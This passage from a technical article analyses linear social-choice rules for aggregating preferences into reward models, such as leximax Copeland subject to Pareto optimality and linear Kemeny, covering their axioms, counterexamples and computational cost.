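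The errors also add up to zero, because the actual wins and the predicted wins each total the number of pairs. If the feature vectors are affinely independent, the two conditions force every error to be zero, so the Copeland result holds again. This is the case in which a linear model can produce every ranking.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also use their result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many properties. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses. The share of labellers who prefer a given response in a pair is then 0 or 1, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the majority-label loss are identical. With unrestricted rewards, the fit satisfies PMC and ranks a Condorcet winner first. They call this "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of hiring more labellers, and they recommend majority labels if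 developers collect several judgments per pair.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because each majority is just one person's label. A fit that follows one label per pair agrees with the majority of the dataset, but a wider population might disagree with many of those labels. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that PO can fail in this setting. If the labels are y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, each pair is formally unanimous, but the fit gives all three responses the same reward.

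Under a linear restriction, collecting one label per pair also makes a unanimous preference look the same as a narrow majority. Collecting more labels solves this only if the developer keeps the counts. Reducing the labels to majority verdicts, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, discards the information that a linear rule needs to satisfy PO.

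## Filling the ranking one position at a time

To satisfy PO, a linear rule must use both the winner of each pair and which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues built such a rule, starting from Copeland scores. Sorting candidates by Copeland score often gives a ranking that no linear model can produce, so they fill the ranking from the top, giving each position to the highest-scoring candidate that a linear model can place there. This rule, leximax Copeland, is still majority-only, so it violates PO for some sets of candidates. Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints fixes this and gives leximax Copeland subject to PO, or LCPO.

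### The procedure

1. Compute each candidate's Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all voters agree.
3. For the first open position, try the remaining candidates in order of score, breaking ties by a fixed order such as the alphabet. Give the position to the first candidate that passes the test below.
4. Repeat step 3 until every position is full.

The test is the linear program used earlier to check whether a ranking is reachable. Suppose c₁, …, c_r already hold the first r positions and the rule is trying candidate c. It looks for a θ with a reward gap of at least 1 between each of these pairs:

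- c₁ over c₂, c₂ over c₃, and so on down to c_r over c
- c over every other remaining candidate
- a over b, for every pair in which all voters prefer a

The rule never has to change an earlier position. At the start, any voter's ballot is a reachable ranking that respects all the unanimous pairs, so at least one candidate can come first. After that, each accepted candidate comes with a θ that meets all the conditions so far. If this θ ties some remaining candidates, a tiny change to it breaks the tie without closing any required gap, so some candidate can always take the next position. The last program's θ induces the whole ranking, so the rule also produces a reward function.

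In Example 1 no pair is unanimous, and the Copeland scores of a, b, c and d are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Position | Candidate tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | accepted: θ = (2, 1) puts it first |
| 2 | b | accepted with the same θ |
| 3 | c | rejected: d would be last |
| 3 | d | accepted with the same θ |
| 4 | c | the only candidate left |

The output is a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, which is voter 2's ballot. It differs from the majority ranking only in the order of c and d.

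In Example 2, the Copeland order is a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c. A linear model can produce this order, so LCPO outputs it. All three voters prefer e to c, and LCPO's ranking agrees with them, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks c above e.

### How the unanimous pairs change the outcome

The nine-candidate instance shows the effect of the constraints when the profile has ballots 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123 and 4123. Every voter in this profile ranks c* above p₁. The Copeland scores are 8 for c*, 6 for p₁ and p₂, 5 for p₃ and p₄, 2 for n₃ and n₄, and 1 for n₁ and n₂.

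LCPO tries c* first and rejects it because c* lies in the convex hull of the other candidates. The next candidates, p₁ and p₂, tie. Without the constraints, a tie-break in favour of p₁ would put it first, even though all five voters prefer c* to p₁. LCPO rejects p₁ because the list of unanimous pairs contains c* over p₁. It then accepts p₂, which comes first on the ballot 2134.

The ballots 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241 and 4123 produce the same majorities, but here every voter ranks c* above p₂, so LCPO puts p₁ first instead.

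In the first profile, c* and p₁ take the next positions after p₂. If p₃ wins its tie with p₄, the output is the ballot 2134. The order of the p candidates then determines the order of the last four candidates, because a linear model must rank the n candidates in the reverse order of the p candidates. For example, n₃ and n₄ tie on score, but only n₄ can come right after p₄.

### Cost

With m candidates, there are m options for the first position, m − 1 for the second, and so on. If all but one of the options for a position fail, the last needs no test, because some candidate must fit. LCPO therefore solves at most m(m − 1)/2 linear programs, each with one unknown per feature.

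Nasipuri and colleagues object that each of these programs includes every unanimous pair. Their method, which allows departures from linearity, solves a single larger program. For the 2,000 statements in their Habermas Machine experiment, LCPO could need almost two million programs, which would take about 23 days at one second each. They did not include LCPO in their experiments, so the comparison is based on these counts, not measured times.

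Several shortcuts reduce the work. If the whole Copeland order is reachable, one program is enough to confirm it. A candidate needs no test if all voters rank it below another remaining candidate. Some constraints can also be dropped because they follow from others, since the gaps between candidates add up. In the first nine-candidate profile, voters are unanimous on 21 pairs, but 17 constraints suffice because placing c* above each n candidate follows from placing c* above p₁ and p₁ above that candidate.

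### The four guarantees

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. The proofs rely on reachable ballots to different degrees.

PO holds because every θ the rule accepts respects all the unanimous pairs. Reachable ballots matter only because they ensure that such a θ exists, and one is enough.

For PMC, suppose the majority ranking exists. Its top candidate beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to 0, so sorting by Copeland score gives this ranking. The ranking also respects every unanimous pair, because a unanimous pair is a majority pair. If some θ induces the ranking, that θ passes the test at every position, and LCPO accepts the candidates in order. The ballots don't need to be reachable for this argument, because PMC applies only when the majority ranking is reachable.

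For majority consistency, suppose more than half the voters rank a first. Then a beats every other candidate and is the only one with a score of m − 1, so the rule tries it first. It passes because the ballot of any voter who ranks a first is a reachable ranking that respects all the unanimous pairs. This step relies on the assumption, because it needs at least one of those voters to have a reachable ballot.

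The published proof is not quite right that candidate a has the highest score whenever it is first on "at least half" of the ballots. If one voter submits a ≻ b ≻ c and another b ≻ c ≻ a, then a is first on half the ballots but beats nobody, while b beats c. The guarantee still holds because it covers only candidates ranked first on more than half the ballots.

The proof of winner monotonicity compares the first position before and after a voter raises the winner a:

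- The score of a cannot fall, and no other score can rise. Every candidate that the rule now tries before a is therefore one that it tried before a, and rejected, the first time.
- The list of unanimous pairs can only grow. Pairs without a stay the same. No unanimous pair placed another candidate above a, since a came first in a ranking that respected them all, and raising a cannot create one. The only possible additions place a above someone.
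- With the same constraints or more, every candidate that failed the test still fails.
- The old output ranking still passes, because it has a first and so respects any new pair. The rule therefore accepts a.

Ge and colleagues' model allows only reachable ballots, so the guarantee formally covers a change only if the altered ballot is still reachable. It covers no changes in Example 1, because voters 1 and 2 already rank a first and voter 3 has no reachable ballot that would raise it. But the proof doesn't rely on the altered ballot being reachable, so LCPO would still put a first if voter 3 could submit b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d.

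### Combining two groups

LCPO violates separability. The ballots below, written from first place to last, have the Copeland scores that Ge and colleagues give in their proof.

| Group | Ballots | Scores of a, b, c, d, e, f, g |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters | agdefbc, bacedgf, baedfgc, cefgbad, dcfgbea | 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| Three voters | adbfcge, baedcgf, abcedfg | 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 |
| All eight | all of the above | 5, 6, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 |

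If ties go to the earlier letter, each group separately produces a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g, but the combined group ranks b first. In the larger group, b beats a by 4 to 1 but loses to both f and g by 3 to 2. In the smaller group, a beats b by 2 to 1, and all three voters rank b above f and g. When the groups merge, b wins each of these three contests by 5 to 3. Copeland scores ignore the size of a majority, so b's narrow defeats in the larger group count against it as much as heavy defeats would.

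Linearity does not cause this failure. Ge and colleagues use seven features and place each of the seven candidates at a different unit vector, so a linear model can produce every ranking and LCPO coincides with the ordinary Copeland rule.

### Priority for the top positions

A leximax rule never puts a worse candidate in a high position to improve the positions below it, so its ranking can contradict the majority on many pairs. Suppose we replace each of b, c and d in Example 1 with ten near-copies, spaced very slightly apart along the second feature. Candidate a still beats everyone, so LCPO puts it first, followed by the copies of b. As before, the copies of d must then come above the copies of c, which contradicts the majority on all 100 pairs of a copy of c and a copy of d.

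Voter 3's ballot ranks the copies of b first, then those of c, then those of d, with a last. It disagrees with the majority only on the 30 pairs that involve a. It would do far better under a rule that counted disagreements.

This result is partly due to majority consistency, which requires the output to rank a first because two of the three voters do. But LCPO also gives each later position priority over those below it, which none of the four properties requires. That makes sense when the top of the ranking matters most, such as when one candidate will receive a prize, but less so for a reward model that will often have to compare two mediocre responses.

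### Leximax plurality

Ge and colleagues describe "leximax" as a general tool for adapting rules that sort candidates by score. Their second example, leximax plurality, fills positions as LCPO does but tries candidates in order of first-place votes. It satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and, unlike LCPO, separability.

The first two properties are easy to check. The candidate with the most first places can always come first, because any ballot that ranks it first is a reachable ranking. A candidate with more than half the first places therefore wins, and raising the winner on a ballot never reduces its number of first places.

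Separability holds because first-place votes from two groups add up. Suppose the rule gives a position to the same candidate x in both groups, with the same candidates above it. If another candidate y has more first places than x in the merged profile, it must have more in at least one group. In that group, the rule tried y before x and rejected it because no θ could place it there. Whether such a θ exists depends only on the features and the positions already filled, so the rule rejects y in the merged profile too.

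Plurality ignores everything below first place, so leximax plurality violates PMC. Suppose three voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c, two submit b ≻ c ≻ a and two submit c ≻ b ≻ a. The majority ranking is b ≻ c ≻ a, but a has the most first-place votes, so leximax plurality puts a first even if every ranking of the three is reachable.

It also violates PO, and careful tie-breaking doesn't prevent this. Consider candidates p = (1, 0), q = (1, 1), r = (0, 1), x = (0.7, 0.7) and y = (0.6, 0.6), with six voters:

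| Voters | Parameter vector | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | p ≻ q ≻ x ≻ y ≻ r |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | r ≻ q ≻ x ≻ y ≻ p |
| 1 | (2, 1) | q ≻ x ≻ p ≻ y ≻ r |

Leximax plurality puts p first and r second, a ranking that the vector (−1, −1.2) produces. r can be above q only if θ₁ is negative, and p can be above r only if θ₂ is even lower, so both weights must be negative. Because q, x and y lie on one line through the origin, negative weights rank them y ≻ x ≻ q. The output is therefore p ≻ r ≻ y ≻ x ≻ q, although all six voters rank q above x and x above y.

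Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints fixes this but makes the rule lose separability. With the constraints, these six voters produce p ≻ q ≻ x ≻ y ≻ r. In a second group, two voters submit that same ranking and one submits p ≻ r ≻ y ≻ x ≻ q. Their only unanimous pairs are those with p on top, and if ties go to the earlier letter, the rule outputs the same ranking as for the first group. When the two groups are merged, no pair is unanimous, so there are no constraints. r then takes second place with its two first-place votes, and the output changes to p ≻ r ≻ y ≻ x ≻ q.

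### When no ballot is reachable

If no voter's ballot is reachable, LCPO may have no valid output. In the earlier example, the candidates have one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. If everyone ranks the candidate with value 1 first, which no θ can do, LCPO cannot fill even the first position, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out.

A developer can check for this before starting by running one linear program with only the unanimous pairs as constraints. If the program has a solution, LCPO will produce a full ranking, even if the ballots aren't reachable. If it has no solution, no linear rule can satisfy PO for that profile, and the developer has to either drop some unanimous pairs or give up strict linearity.

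### What the rule needs to know

Besides the features, LCPO takes only the direction of each pairwise majority and the list of unanimous pairs as input. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample of voters.

Datasets often don't record which pairs were unanimous. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects deliberately reduce several people's judgments to a majority vote before training.

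The number of ballots needed to estimate the majorities depends on how close they are. If 60% of a population prefers one candidate, about 15% of random samples of 25 voters will show a majority for the other, but only about 2% of samples of 101 will. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) gives a bound on the order of log³(m/δ)/ε² for the number of sampled ballots needed to find the Copeland winner, where δ is the acceptable chance of error and ε is the share of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, but it covers only the winner, and LCPO uses every candidate's score.

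Another approach is to fit a parameter vector to each voter's few answers, use it to fill in the rest of that voter's ballot, and then run the rule. Ge and colleagues note that earlier projects on collective decisions worked this way. Every ballot is then reachable by construction, so LCPO always has an output. However, unanimity on a pair may come from the fitted models rather than from the voters' own preferences.

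*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests a way to avoid modelling each person. It proves that two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of the voters' parameter vectors, whereas one comparison identifies their average but not their spread. One could then use the distribution to calculate the majority on any pair, including pairs that nobody compared. Unanimity is harder to establish, because even a tiny error in the estimated distribution can make 99.9% agreement indistinguishable from 100%.

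### False and missing unanimous pairs

A small sample of voters can be unanimous on a pair even when the population is not. If 95% of a population agree on a pair, it looks unanimous in 77% of samples of 5 voters, 36% of samples of 20 and 0.6% of samples of 100. When that happens, LCPO treats a large majority as an absolute constraint. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the population disagree, a developer would need about 300 voters who all agree.

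The false pairs can also easily contradict each other if different voters judge different pairs. This cannot happen if the same voters judge every pair and at least one of them has a reachable ballot. Suppose a developer collects one label for each of the six pairs in Example 1, each from a randomly chosen voter. Every pair is then formally unanimous, so LCPO has an output only if the six labels form a reachable ranking, which has a probability of 126/729, or about 17%.

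Voters' mistakes have the opposite effect, erasing true unanimous pairs. If 100 voters agree on a pair but each has a 2% chance of clicking the wrong button, the recorded answers are unanimous only 13% of the time. A missing pair usually does less harm than a false one, because Copeland scores already favour the candidate that everyone prefers. The output can go wrong only where linearity forces the rule to depart from the order of the scores. In the nine-candidate instance, one wrong click on c* and p₁ would let p₁ come first.

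Counting a pair as unanimous when at least 95% of voters agree on it might reduce both problems, but with any threshold below 100%, the rule may have no output. Majorities just short of 100% can be incompatible in a linear model, as in the earlier example of a regular figure with a candidate at its centre.

These difficulties largely disappear when the voters are a few principles, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's setting. With three principles, a developer can collect all three verdicts on every pair instead of sampling. If the voters are thousands of human raters, few pairs will be unanimous, so LCPO becomes almost the same as plain leximax Copeland.

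### Candidates outside the data

LCPO's guarantees cover only the candidates that the voters compared. Many parameter vectors induce the same ranking of those candidates, and the rule doesn't specify which vector to use for new candidates. In Example 2, both (10, 30) and (10, 21) induce a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c with every gap at least 1, so the linear program may return either.

Suppose a new candidate f = (−5, 2) arrives. Its reward is 1 for voters 1 and 2 and 5 for voter 3, so all three would rank it above c, whose reward is always 0. The vector (10, 30) also ranks f above c, with a reward of 10, but (10, 21) gives f a reward of −8 and ranks it below c. Hollender and Kraiczy address this by defining PO over every possible comparison, including those missing from the data. To meet that definition, a developer using LCPO would need another criterion for choosing among the vectors that produce its ranking,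 and in some profiles none of those vectors may meet it.

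## Choosing the reachable ranking with the fewest disagreements

LCPO gives each position priority over those below it, so its ranking can contradict the majority on many pairs. The Kemeny rule treats all pairs alike and picks the ranking that disagrees least often with the ballots. To use it in a linear model, we search only among the reachable rankings. Ge and colleagues call this the linear Kemeny rule.

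It helps to split the number of disagreements into two parts. A ranking that follows the majority on a pair disagrees only with the minority. One that reverses the pair disagrees with the majority instead, which adds the margin, meaning the majority's votes minus the minority's. For any ranking,

disagreements = all minority votes + margins of the reversed pairs

The first part is the same for every ranking, so the rule minimises the second.

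In Example 1, all six pairs split two to one. A ranking therefore disagrees with six votes, plus one more for each pair it orders against the majority. The table lists the 12 reachable rankings, six of them as reverses of the other six.

| Ranking | Disagreements | Disagreements of its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c | 7 | 11 |
| b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c | 8 | 10 |
| b ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c | 9 | 9 |
| b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a | 10 | 8 |
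| b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a | 9 | 9 |
| c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a | 10 | 8 |

Linear Kemeny returns a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, which has 7 disagreements, one more than the unreachable majority ranking. LCPO returns the same ranking here.

The search must cover only strict rankings. The formula in Ge and colleagues' paper allows all parameter vectors and does not count ties as disagreements, so the all-zero vector, which ties every alternative, would be optimal with zero disagreements.

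### What the rule keeps

Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC. If a majority ranking exists, any other ranking reverses at least one majority and so has more disagreements in total. The rule therefore outputs the majority ranking whenever it is reachable. In Example 2, the rule outputs a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c, which places e above c, as all three voters want.

The rule also satisfies separability, because a ranking's total disagreements in a merged profile are the sum of its totals in the two groups. If a ranking has the lowest total in each group, it therefore has the lowest total in the merged profile. Any ranking that ties with it in the merged profile must also tie with it in both groups, so a fixed order for breaking ties chooses the same ranking.

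Winner monotonicity holds too. Suppose the output ranks a first and a voter raises a past k other candidates. The output's total disagreements fall by k, because it ranks a above all of them. No other ranking's total can fall by more than k, so the output stays the same.

### How it overrules a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that linear Kemeny violates both PO and majority consistency, using an example with 20 candidates and seven features. The candidates form seven groups. In the first group, candidate 1 has the value 2,000,000 on the first feature, candidate 2 has the same value on the second, and both have 0 elsewhere. In the second group, candidate 3 has 200,000 on the second feature, candidate 5 has 200,000 on the third, and candidate 4 is halfway between them. Each later group repeats this pattern with the next pair of features, on a scale ten times smaller than the one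 before. The last group uses the seventh feature and the first.

There are six voters:

| Voter | Parameter vector | Group that the voter reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3) | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 1, 7, 6, 5, 4) | 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 2, 1, 7, 6, 5) | 9, 10, 11 |
| 4 | (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 7, 6) | 12, 13, 14 |
| 5 | (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 7) | 15, 16, 17 |
| 6 | (7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 18, 19, 20 |

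All the weights lie between 1 and 7, and the scale drops tenfold from group to group, so every voter ranks the groups in the same order. Within a group, the order depends on two weights. For example, a voter ranks 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 if θ₂ is greater than θ₃, and 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 if θ₂ is smaller. These three candidates lie on a line, so no other strict order of them is reachable.

The majority ranking lists the candidates from 1 to 20. A linear model could produce it only if θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁, which is impossible, so every reachable ranking reverses at least one group.

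| Group | Majority order requires | Vote on each pair | Disagreements if kept | Disagreements if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | θ₁ > θ₂ | 6–0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 4, 5 | θ₂ > θ₃ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |
| 6, 7, 8 | θ₃ > θ₄ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |
| 9, 10, 11 | θ₄ > θ₅ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |
| 12, 13, 14 | θ₅ > θ₆ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |
| 15, 16, 17 | θ₆ > θ₇ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |
| 18, 19, 20 | θ₇ > θ₁ | 5–1 | 3 | 15 |

The majority ranking has 18 disagreements. Reversing the first group, candidates 1 and 2, raises the total to 24, and reversing any other group raises it to 30. Each voter's ballot reverses exactly one group of three, so copying any ballot gives 30 disagreements. The vector (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2) reverses only the first group and keeps the groups in order, so it attains the minimum of 24. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 above 1, although all six voters rank 1 first.

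The halfway candidates cause this. A pair with a 5–1 vote has a margin of 4, so reversing it adds 4 disagreements, while reversing the unanimous pair adds 6. If each group had only its two end candidates, the rule would therefore reverse one of the 5–1 pairs. A halfway candidate turns one such pair into three that can only be reversed together, which adds 12 disagreements, so the rule reverses the unanimous pair instead.

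This can't happen with two features. If all voters agree on some pair, their parameter vectors lie in one half-plane. A middle voter's ballot then agrees with at least half the voters on every pair, by the earlier argument about half-planes. A ranking with the fewest disagreements must therefore follow every strict majority, including every unanimous one. Four features are enough for a violation, with three voters and 14 candidates, if we shorten the cycle to four weights and put four candidates on each of the three longer lines. Reversing the unanimous pair then adds 3 disagreements, while reversing any of those lines adds 6.

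Linear Kemeny can violate majority consistency even with only two features. In the earlier variant of Example 1, ten near-copies replace each of b, c and d, and two of the three voters rank a first. LCPO's ranking has 565 disagreements, while voter 3's ballot, which puts a last, has 495. Any reachable ranking with a first must reverse the majority on at least 100 pairs, which brings its total to at least 565 disagreements, so linear Kemeny doesn't put a first. It does put a first when there is only one copy of each candidate, so its winner can depend on how many similar candidates are in the data.

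### Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints

As with LCPO, we can restrict the search to rankings that order each pair the way voters do whenever they all agree. This version, linear Kemeny subject to PO, still satisfies PMC, because the majority ranking also orders those pairs that way. But it violates separability, as Ge and colleagues show by adding a second group of voters to the 20-candidate example.

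In the first group, the constraint excludes the ranking with 24 disagreements. The six voters' ballots then tie at 30 disagreements each. Suppose we break the tie by choosing voter 1's ballot, which reverses candidates 3, 4 and 5.

The second group has three voters. Two submit voter 1's ballot, and the third has the vector (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2), which places 2 above 1. The majority ranking is voter 1's ballot, so the rule outputs that ballot for this group too.

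When the groups merge, eight of the nine voters rank 1 above 2. The pair is no longer unanimous, and the constraint disappears.

| Group of candidates | Vote on each pair | Disagreements if kept | Disagreements if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8–1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6–3 | 9 | 18 |
| Each of the other five | 8–1 | 3 | 24 |

Keeping every group in the majority's order would give 25 disagreements, but a linear model still cannot produce that ranking. Reversing 3, 4 and 5 gives 34 disagreements, while reversing 1 and 2 gives 32. The merged output therefore places 2 above 1, although the rule placed 1 above 2 for each group separately. Eight of the nine voters rank 1 first, so the constrained rule also violates majority consistency.

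The unconstrained rule was separable because both groups and the merged profile had the same list of permitted rankings. With the constraints, the list depends on the profile. Merging the groups can add rankings to the list, and one of these may have fewer total disagreements than the ranking both groups agreed on.

Like LCPO, the constrained Kemeny rule satisfies PO, PMC and winner monotonicity but not separability. LCPO also satisfies majority consistency, but the constrained rule returns a ranking with the fewest disagreements among reachable rankings that respect the unanimous pairs.

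### Searching the cells

Ge and colleagues suggest computing the score of every ranking and testing which rankings are reachable. With few features, going directly through the cells of the parameter space is much faster. Moving from one cell to the next usually swaps a single pair, so the total changes by that pair's margin. In Example 1, one full turn of θ passes through all 12 cells, with totals of 7, 8, 9, 10, 9, 10, 11, 10, 9, 8, 9 and 8.

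For 100 candidates with three features, Cover's recurrence gives about 24 million cells, which is few enough to search completely. With hundreds of features, as in an embedding, a complete search is infeasible.

In *Computing Kemeny Rankings From d-Euclidean Preferences*, Hamm, Lackner and Rapberger use the same idea for voters who rank candidates by their distance from an ideal point. They require the output ranking to come from an ideal point too, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions. Linear rankings are a limiting case of this model, in which the ideal point moves infinitely far away in the direction of θ.

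Restricting the output to reachable rankings makes the problem easier. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2021), in *Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for 2-dimensional Euclidean preferences*, show that finding the best unrestricted ranking is NP-hard even for distance-based ballots in two dimensions. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* that such hardness is possible because the best ranking may lie outside the set from which the ballots come. The NP-hardness carries over to linear ballots with three features, because we can turn distance into a linear reward by adding each candidate's squared length as a third feature.

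### When the number of features grows

With many features, the problem resembles a known geometric one. Each pair that isn't tied has a difference vector, the majority's preferred candidate minus the other, weighted by the pair's margin. A parameter vector θ follows the majority on that pair if the difference vector lies in the open half-space centred on θ. Linear Kemeny therefore amounts to finding the open half-space that contains the greatest total weight.

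Johnson and Preparata (1978) studied this as the densest hemisphere problem, which is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set. The problem came from political science, where each point represented a voter's preferences on d issues, and the centre of the best hemisphere was a position that a majority would probably support. In linear Kemeny, each point represents a pair of candidates.

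Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm that takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps for n points in a fixed number of dimensions d. They note that it also works with weights, and they recommend it for small d, say 4 or less. With m candidates, n is at most m(m − 1)/2, so the number of steps grows roughly as m^(2d−2) log m.

They prove that the problem is NP-complete if d is part of the input. Their proof encodes a puzzle in which each clause names two yes-or-no variables and a desired value for each. The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each variable becomes a coordinate of θ, and extra points force that coordinate away from zero so that its sign can represent yes or no. Each clause becomes a point that the hemisphere can contain only if at least one of the two signs is right.

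Linear Kemeny is a special case of the weighted problem, so this proof alone does not show that linear Kemeny is hard. But if every candidate has its own feature, every ranking is reachable and linear Kemeny becomes ordinary Kemeny, which is NP-hard even with four voters. The usual workaround is to minimize a convex loss instead of the number of disagreements, which has the drawback described earlier.

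Fixing the number of features may not help much once that number reaches ten or twenty. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that, for general linear inequalities, deciding whether some vector satisfies a given number of them is W[1]-hard in the dimension d. This is strong evidence that d must appear in the exponent of the running time. Hamm and colleagues leave this question open for their version of the Kemeny problem.

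The general hemisphere problem is also hard to approximate. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) draws on earlier work to show that we can't efficiently distinguish sets of points where some hemisphere contains nearly all the points from sets where no hemisphere contains much more than half. Linear Kemeny is easier to approximate because the voters have supplied some reachable rankings.

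### Copying the best ballot

A faster alternative is to return the voter's ballot that has the lowest total disagreement with all the others. Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, study such rules for judgment aggregation, where minimising disagreement is also intractable. In linear social choice, the output is reachable because every ballot is, and one linear program finds a θ that induces it. The output always satisfies PO, since every ballot respects all unanimous pairs.

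In Example 1, the three ballots have totals of 8, 7 and 9, so this method returns voter 2's ballot, as linear Kemeny does. In the 20-candidate example, all six ballots tie at 30, which is 25% above the minimum of 24.

The best ballot never has more than twice the disagreements of the best ranking. To see this, let σ be a ranking with the fewest disagreements, T, among n voters. The average voter disagrees with σ on T/n pairs, so some voter i disagrees with it on at most T/n. If voters i and j disagree on a pair, at least one of them disagrees with σ on it. The number of pairs on which i and j disagree is therefore at most the number for i and σ plus the number for j and σ. This is the triangle inequality. Adding up over the n − 1 other voters gives

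total for i's ballot ≤ T + (n − 2) · T/n = (2 − 2/n) · T

The best ballot has no more disagreements than i's. The argument doesn't require σ to be reachable, so the best ballot, and hence linear Kemeny, has less than twice the disagreements of the best unrestricted ranking. Hamm and colleagues state the same factor of 2 for distance-based rankings. The largest ratio they knew of was 8/7. Example 1 has a larger ratio, 7/6, and also works in their setting because the middle candidate can never be the farthest from an ideal point.

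For linear rankings, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2. If ten weights form a cycle, as in the 20-candidate example, with one pair of candidates for each link, and each of ten voters reverses a different pair, the majority ranking has 10 disagreements but is unreachable. The best reachable ranking has 18, which gives a ratio of 1.8.

The typical increase in disagreements may be far smaller. Hamm and colleagues generated 7,800 random elections in two dimensions, with 4 to 7 candidates and 3 to 15 voters. Restricting the output to reachable rankings increased the number of disagreements in only 84 elections, by at most 11%. Such increases became more common with more candidates, rising from 0.05% of elections with four candidates to 2.7% with seven. The distance model allows more rankings than a linear model with the same features, so these figures probably understate how much requiring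 a linear model increases disagreements.

### Objections to copying one voter

A rule that always copied voter 1 would also satisfy PO, so satisfying it is little reassurance here. Choosing the best ballot is less arbitrary, since the choice depends on all the ballots, but the output still adopts one voter's view on every pair, including views that nobody else shares.

This can violate PMC. Suppose all rankings of four candidates are reachable and three voters submit b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d, a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d and a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c. The majority ranking, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, has 3 disagreements, but no voter submitted it, and each ballot has 4 disagreements. One remedy is to start from the best ballot and keep swapping neighbouring candidates, as long as the new ranking is reachable, keeps the unanimous pairs in order and lowers the total number of disagreements. In this example, a single swap produces the majority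 ranking. In general, the search may stop before it reaches the best ranking, but its result still satisfies PO and stays within the factor of 2.

Copying the best ballot is hardest to justify when the voters are a few principles, which is also when PO matters most. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, copying might produce a reward model that ranks responses by helpfulness alone. The other two principles would affect only which ballot is copied.

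With two voters, every ranking that respects their shared preferences disagrees with exactly one of them on each remaining pair, so a compromise has the same total number of disagreements as either voter's own ballot. Hamm and colleagues also consider minimising the largest number of disagreements with any single voter, which favours a compromise if one is reachable. The same search through the cells can find it when there are few features.

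## Adding up the voters' own parameter vectors

Copying the best ballot adopts one voter's view on every pair. If we know the voters' parameter vectors, we can use all of them by multiplying each vector by a positive weight and adding the results. The sum is also a parameter vector, so a linear model can produce its ranking. Each candidate's reward under the sum is the weighted total of its rewards under the individual voters' vectors.

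The sum can still produce ties. In Example 1, the three vectors add up to (1, 0), which gives b and d the same reward. Giving voter 2 slightly more weight breaks the tie and produces a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, the ranking that LCPO and linear Kemeny also return.

### Why the sum respects unanimity

Suppose every voter ranks a above b. Each voter's vector then has a positive dot product with the difference vector x_a − x_b. Any sum of these dot products with positive weights is also positive. This sum equals the dot product of x_a − x_b with the weighted sum of the voters' vectors, so the weighted sum of the vectors also ranks a above b.

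This proof holds even if no one compared a with b. In Example 2, the voters' vectors add up to (1, 3) + (1, 3) + (−1, 0) = (1, 6). With this vector, f = (−5, 2), the additional candidate from the discussion of LCPO, gets a reward of 7 and so ranks above c. All three voters would want this ranking, but LCPO doesn't guarantee it.

The same reasoning proves the stronger form of separability that Noothigattu and colleagues use. If the doctors' summed vector and the nurses' summed vector both rank a above b, the sum of the two does too, as long as merging the groups doesn't change anyone's weight.

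Weighted sums are also the only parameter vectors that respect unanimity in every comparison that could ever arise. To state this exactly, suppose all voters prefer some direction u, meaning that each voter's vector has a positive dot product with u. Then θ respects every unanimous preference, whatever the candidates' features, if and only if

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_nθ_n

where θ₁ to θ_n are the voters' vectors, no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

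We have seen that such a sum respects unanimity, and this still holds when some weights are zero, as long as one is positive. For the converse, take a θ that is not such a sum. If θ is the all-zero vector, it ties two candidates that differ by u, even though every voter prefers the same one. Otherwise, θ lies outside the cone of all sums with non-negative weights. Let p be the point of the cone closest to θ, and let v = p − θ.

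- The dot product of v with p is 0, since otherwise lengthening or shortening p would bring it closer to θ. The dot product of v with θ is therefore −|v|², which is negative.
- No voter's vector has a negative dot product with v, since otherwise we could move from p along that vector, stay in the cone and get closer to θ.

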